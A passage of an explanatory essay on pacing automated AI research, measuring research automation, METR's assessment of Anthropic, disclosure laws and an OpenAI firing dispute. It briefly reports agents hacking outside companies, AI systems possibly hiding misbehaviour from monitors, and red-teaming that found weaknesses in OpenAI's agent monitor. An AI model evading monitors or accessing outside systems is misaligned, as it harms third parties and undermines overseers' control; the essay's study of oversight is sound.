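MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggested that AI researchers could collectively refuse to work for companies that crossed certain lines. They thought this would have to happen soon, since researchers would lose most of their influence once AI could do their jobs.

In a much milder step on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI development, by agreement or by rule. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they warned that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

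The statement had 1,224 signers the next day, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in the newsletter thezvi. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. By one rough count, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say how fast AI should develop, what should trigger a slowdown or who should decide. These omissions helped people with very different views sign. One OpenAI employee signed while opposing any halt to AI development, and another thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban.

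Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was too soft. In his view, it hides how likely many experts think a catastrophe is, and better security and oversight would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. The statement is good evidence that many people who work with the most advanced systems are worried, but it gives little indication of which policy they would support.

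Anthropic had already made a more specific offer in *When AI builds itself*, saying it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, because another would take the lead.

An offer like this is easy to make while nobody can verify a slowdown, and it does not commit Anthropic to anything today. But if several companies made the same offer, the remaining obstacle would be mainly practical. They would need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

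The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes an if-then version of pacing that would address part of this problem. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff away from that research. It could use them to serve customers, build new applications, make AI safer, or help society cope with AI.

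People who disagree about whether an explosion will happen could support the same threshold, because those who think a dramatic acceleration is impossible would expect never to reach it, and those who fear one would have a plan in place. Under IFP's version, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. But someone would have to choose the threshold and notice in time that a company had crossed it, which is difficult if systems improve within weeks.

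Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power for research into new capabilities, without waiting for a threshold to be reached first. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

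Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to pass a common limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. This is simpler to state than a cap on research, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could game the measure. Pachocki notes that it also misses improvements made after a model's initial training, so a software feedback loop could still produce large gains without passing the limit.

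### What pacing could cost

The most common argument against slowing AI development in the United States is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, those chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, so the United States could slow down and still keep its advantage.

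*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less to copy. Chinese companies learn partly by training their models on the answers of American models, and they could steal American methods.

Both arguments support a moderate slowdown better than a long halt. If the two countries began with equally good software, and China's then doubled in efficiency every four months while America's stood still, China would make up for a nine-fold disadvantage in chips in about 13 months. The American advantage could also shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. An agreement with China would be safer than relying on the American lead, and Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to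 begin with.

Any such agreement would need verification. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Governments have verified arms treaties, but building the methods and the trust took decades. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing scheme short of switching off the chips depends on knowing how companies use them, since a company could do forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors.

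Dean and Larsen (2026) say in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that their basic auditing method would not be reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would still miss data centres they don't know about. IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor those without the owner's cooperation, and wants the United States to prepare verification measures with China now.

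Slower development would also delay benefits such as new medicines and economic growth. Moving computing power from research to customers would make up for some of this by letting more people use existing AI, but it would not help a patient whose disease only a later system could cure. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause partly because governments could adjust the speed of development and increase it when security and institutions were ready.

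That flexibility would give officials a lot of power over companies. Nolan reports that the Trump administration spent two months in 2026 restricting advanced models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. A government that could also set the speed of research might favour companies it liked or punish those that criticised it.

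IFP therefore wants any policy to cover only research that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without penalising cautious companies or creating a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse. Published thresholds would help, because officials would have to justify their decisions against them. Leicht expects policymakers to try pacing soon, even if nobody has worked out the details, and fears that without preparation they will choose a flawed version. Companies could avoid some of these risks by agreeing on limits among themselves, but Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, warns that this would raise antitrust problems.

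## What companies should disclose about automating their research

People outside AI companies may not notice when a software intelligence explosion begins, and nobody can control its pace without knowing that it has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Governments and companies could then act on their plans without first arguing about whether it was time.

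People might still disagree about whether AI has automated "half of the labour", because the phrase can mean several things. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI takes over the coding, it has automated half of her old job. She still works 40 hours a week, but she can complete twice as many projects. If she also has agents write code she would not have bothered with before, they might do 95% of the work by volume, although her useful output has only doubled.

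In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic to reduce one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting the fixes as four years of automated labour would exaggerate how much human work AI had replaced. A usable trigger point would need a fixed list of tasks, such as those that researchers did in 2024, and a rule for how much each one counts.

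### What companies could measure

Most public data on research automation consists of AI systems' scores on coding tests. These scores don't show how much work companies hand over to AI, or whether people still check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes measures that would show both.

One measure companies should disclose is capital's share of research spending, meaning the share that goes to computing power rather than salaries. This share should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought chips for a larger training run without automating any research. It could fall during rapid automation if companies were bidding up the pay of a few star researchers.

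A breakdown of how a company uses its chips would be more informative, because it could reveal that the company had moved chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. But the company would have to classify each use honestly, and some uses are ambiguous. For example, an agent that tests a product for customers may also produce data for training the next model.

Companies could also record how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to checking it would show that researchers were delegating more, but hours spent checking are a poor measure of how carefully they check.

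For this reason, Chan and colleagues also want to know how often AI makes high-stakes research decisions, what agents have permission to do, and how many of their errors get past reviewers. A company can report that humans review its AI's proposals even if an employee approves every one within seconds. A fall in recorded incidents could mean that AI systems were behaving better or that they were hiding their misbehaviour better. Trying to defeat the checks gives stronger evidence of whether they work than counting them does. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing this inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents.

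For alignment, the most important comparison is between how much AI speeds up safety research and how much it speeds up other research. Companies could measure this by surveying safety teams separately or by testing AI on both kinds of work. But Chan and colleagues note that safety is harder to measure than capability. A safety team could produce twice as many papers, for example, without making any model safer.

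A controlled experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare the results. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. When it began a larger study that August, many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that this probably made AI look less helpful than it was. They also couldn't reliably time people who were running several agents at once. The experiment becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so companies that want a baseline would have to collect one early.

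Even good data might not settle whether an explosion is coming. At the CSET workshop, experts who expected rapid acceleration and those who expected a plateau made different assumptions about how AI research works, and could interpret the same data differently. Better data would still narrow the disagreement about what is happening now.

### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic's June 2026 account is the fullest from a company so far. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

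In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much AI had increased their output. The median answer was about fourfold, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the answer to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour they work now, in meetings as well as in coding, and considers a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk.

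People still supply most of the judgement in AI research. To test its models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, and asked several models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

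These figures can't show whether Anthropic has automated more of its research than OpenAI, because OpenAI instead compares its agents' workdays with those of its staff. AI companies also have reasons to impress investors. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, staffing and computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of their findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

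METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many test scores. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

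The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI's contribution to research. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

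We would expect the pace of research to double early in a software intelligence explosion, but a feedback loop that later fades could also double it. The difference is whether the pace keeps rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But IFP reports that by August, Epoch's tests showed no recent speed-up. METR's results may differ partly because it could include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could fit a single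 jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the results no longer fit this pattern when the internal models are added. If that is right, anyone who relied on public models would have noticed the acceleration late.

Readers can't check the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other AI developers.

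Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This omission is more troubling than the redactions, because METR could at least see the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, so an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism.

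### A threshold nobody can measure precisely

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this to investors.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

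In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible description of an estimate just below two, but it gave the public little idea of how close the estimate was to the threshold. The two sides were arguing over a difference of a few percent in a quantity that METR could only place between 1.3 and 3. Better measurement would help, but it probably won't remove that much uncertainty in time. A company or government that sets such a threshold should therefore decide beforehand what to do when it is plausible, but not proven, that AI has crossed it. If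 action requires proof, the company can keep going while the evidence is ambiguous.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only internally. Neither law requires developers to disclose how far they have automated their research. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to report certain safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers. But IFP concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents hacked into outside companies.

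Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models mainly once developers place them on the European market, and developers can choose to comply by following its code of practice. A model used only inside the company that developed it may fall outside both the Act and the code.

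Two bills before Congress would cover internal use more directly. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report if an internal model shows, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. If regulators interpreted "when unprompted" narrowly, the requirement would exclude most of the automation that companies have described, because researchers normally tell their agents what to do.

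### What to publish and what to keep confidential

IFP would legally require companies to disclose only information about risk. Companies would have to publish how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. IFP wants them to share other information voluntarily, including how they use their chips, how much work they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

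IFP considers the commercial objections to sharing this information manageable, because the leading companies probably know most of the general science already and the public has a strong interest in the rest. IFP makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. This is reasonable, since publishing a better training method could speed up the race that disclosure is meant to make safer. But disclosing what share of chips runs automated researchers reveals much less than disclosing a method those researchers discovered.

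The weakness of IFP's plan is that it leaves the most important measurements to the companies' discretion. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access but still withheld most of the key evidence from the public. Less cooperative companies could refuse access entirely.

Confidential reporting would help with this. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for it, starting with chip use, the share of spending that goes to capital, high-stakes decisions made by AI, and incidents in which AI undermines human control. They suggest that governments might combine the figures across the industry, which would protect trade secrets. But with only a handful of leading companies, an average could hide one that was pulling ahead, so officials would need to see each company's figures even if they published only the average.

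Companies could also manipulate the figures. If a rule limited how many decisions AI could make, a company might have employees click to approve each one. If regulators measured the amount of code, agents could easily write more or less of it. Using several measures makes this harder, because a company hiding its automation would have to produce misleading figures for spending, staffing and chip use that were consistent with one another. Auditors would still need to see the underlying records.

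### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees may notice misleading figures before auditors do, but a dispute at OpenAI shows that discussing sensitive matters with outsiders can be risky for them. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

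The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, including someone who works on safety. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an approved evaluator might get them fired, they will probably say less, and the evaluator will learn less about the company.

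SB 53 protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for reports about security flaws, legal violations and dangers to the public. Neither clearly covers an employee who tells an evaluator that the company's research is accelerating more than it has admitted, since the acceleration may be neither illegal nor obviously dangerous. Companies could partly address this by agreeing in writing, before an assessment begins, on what their staff may tell the evaluator.
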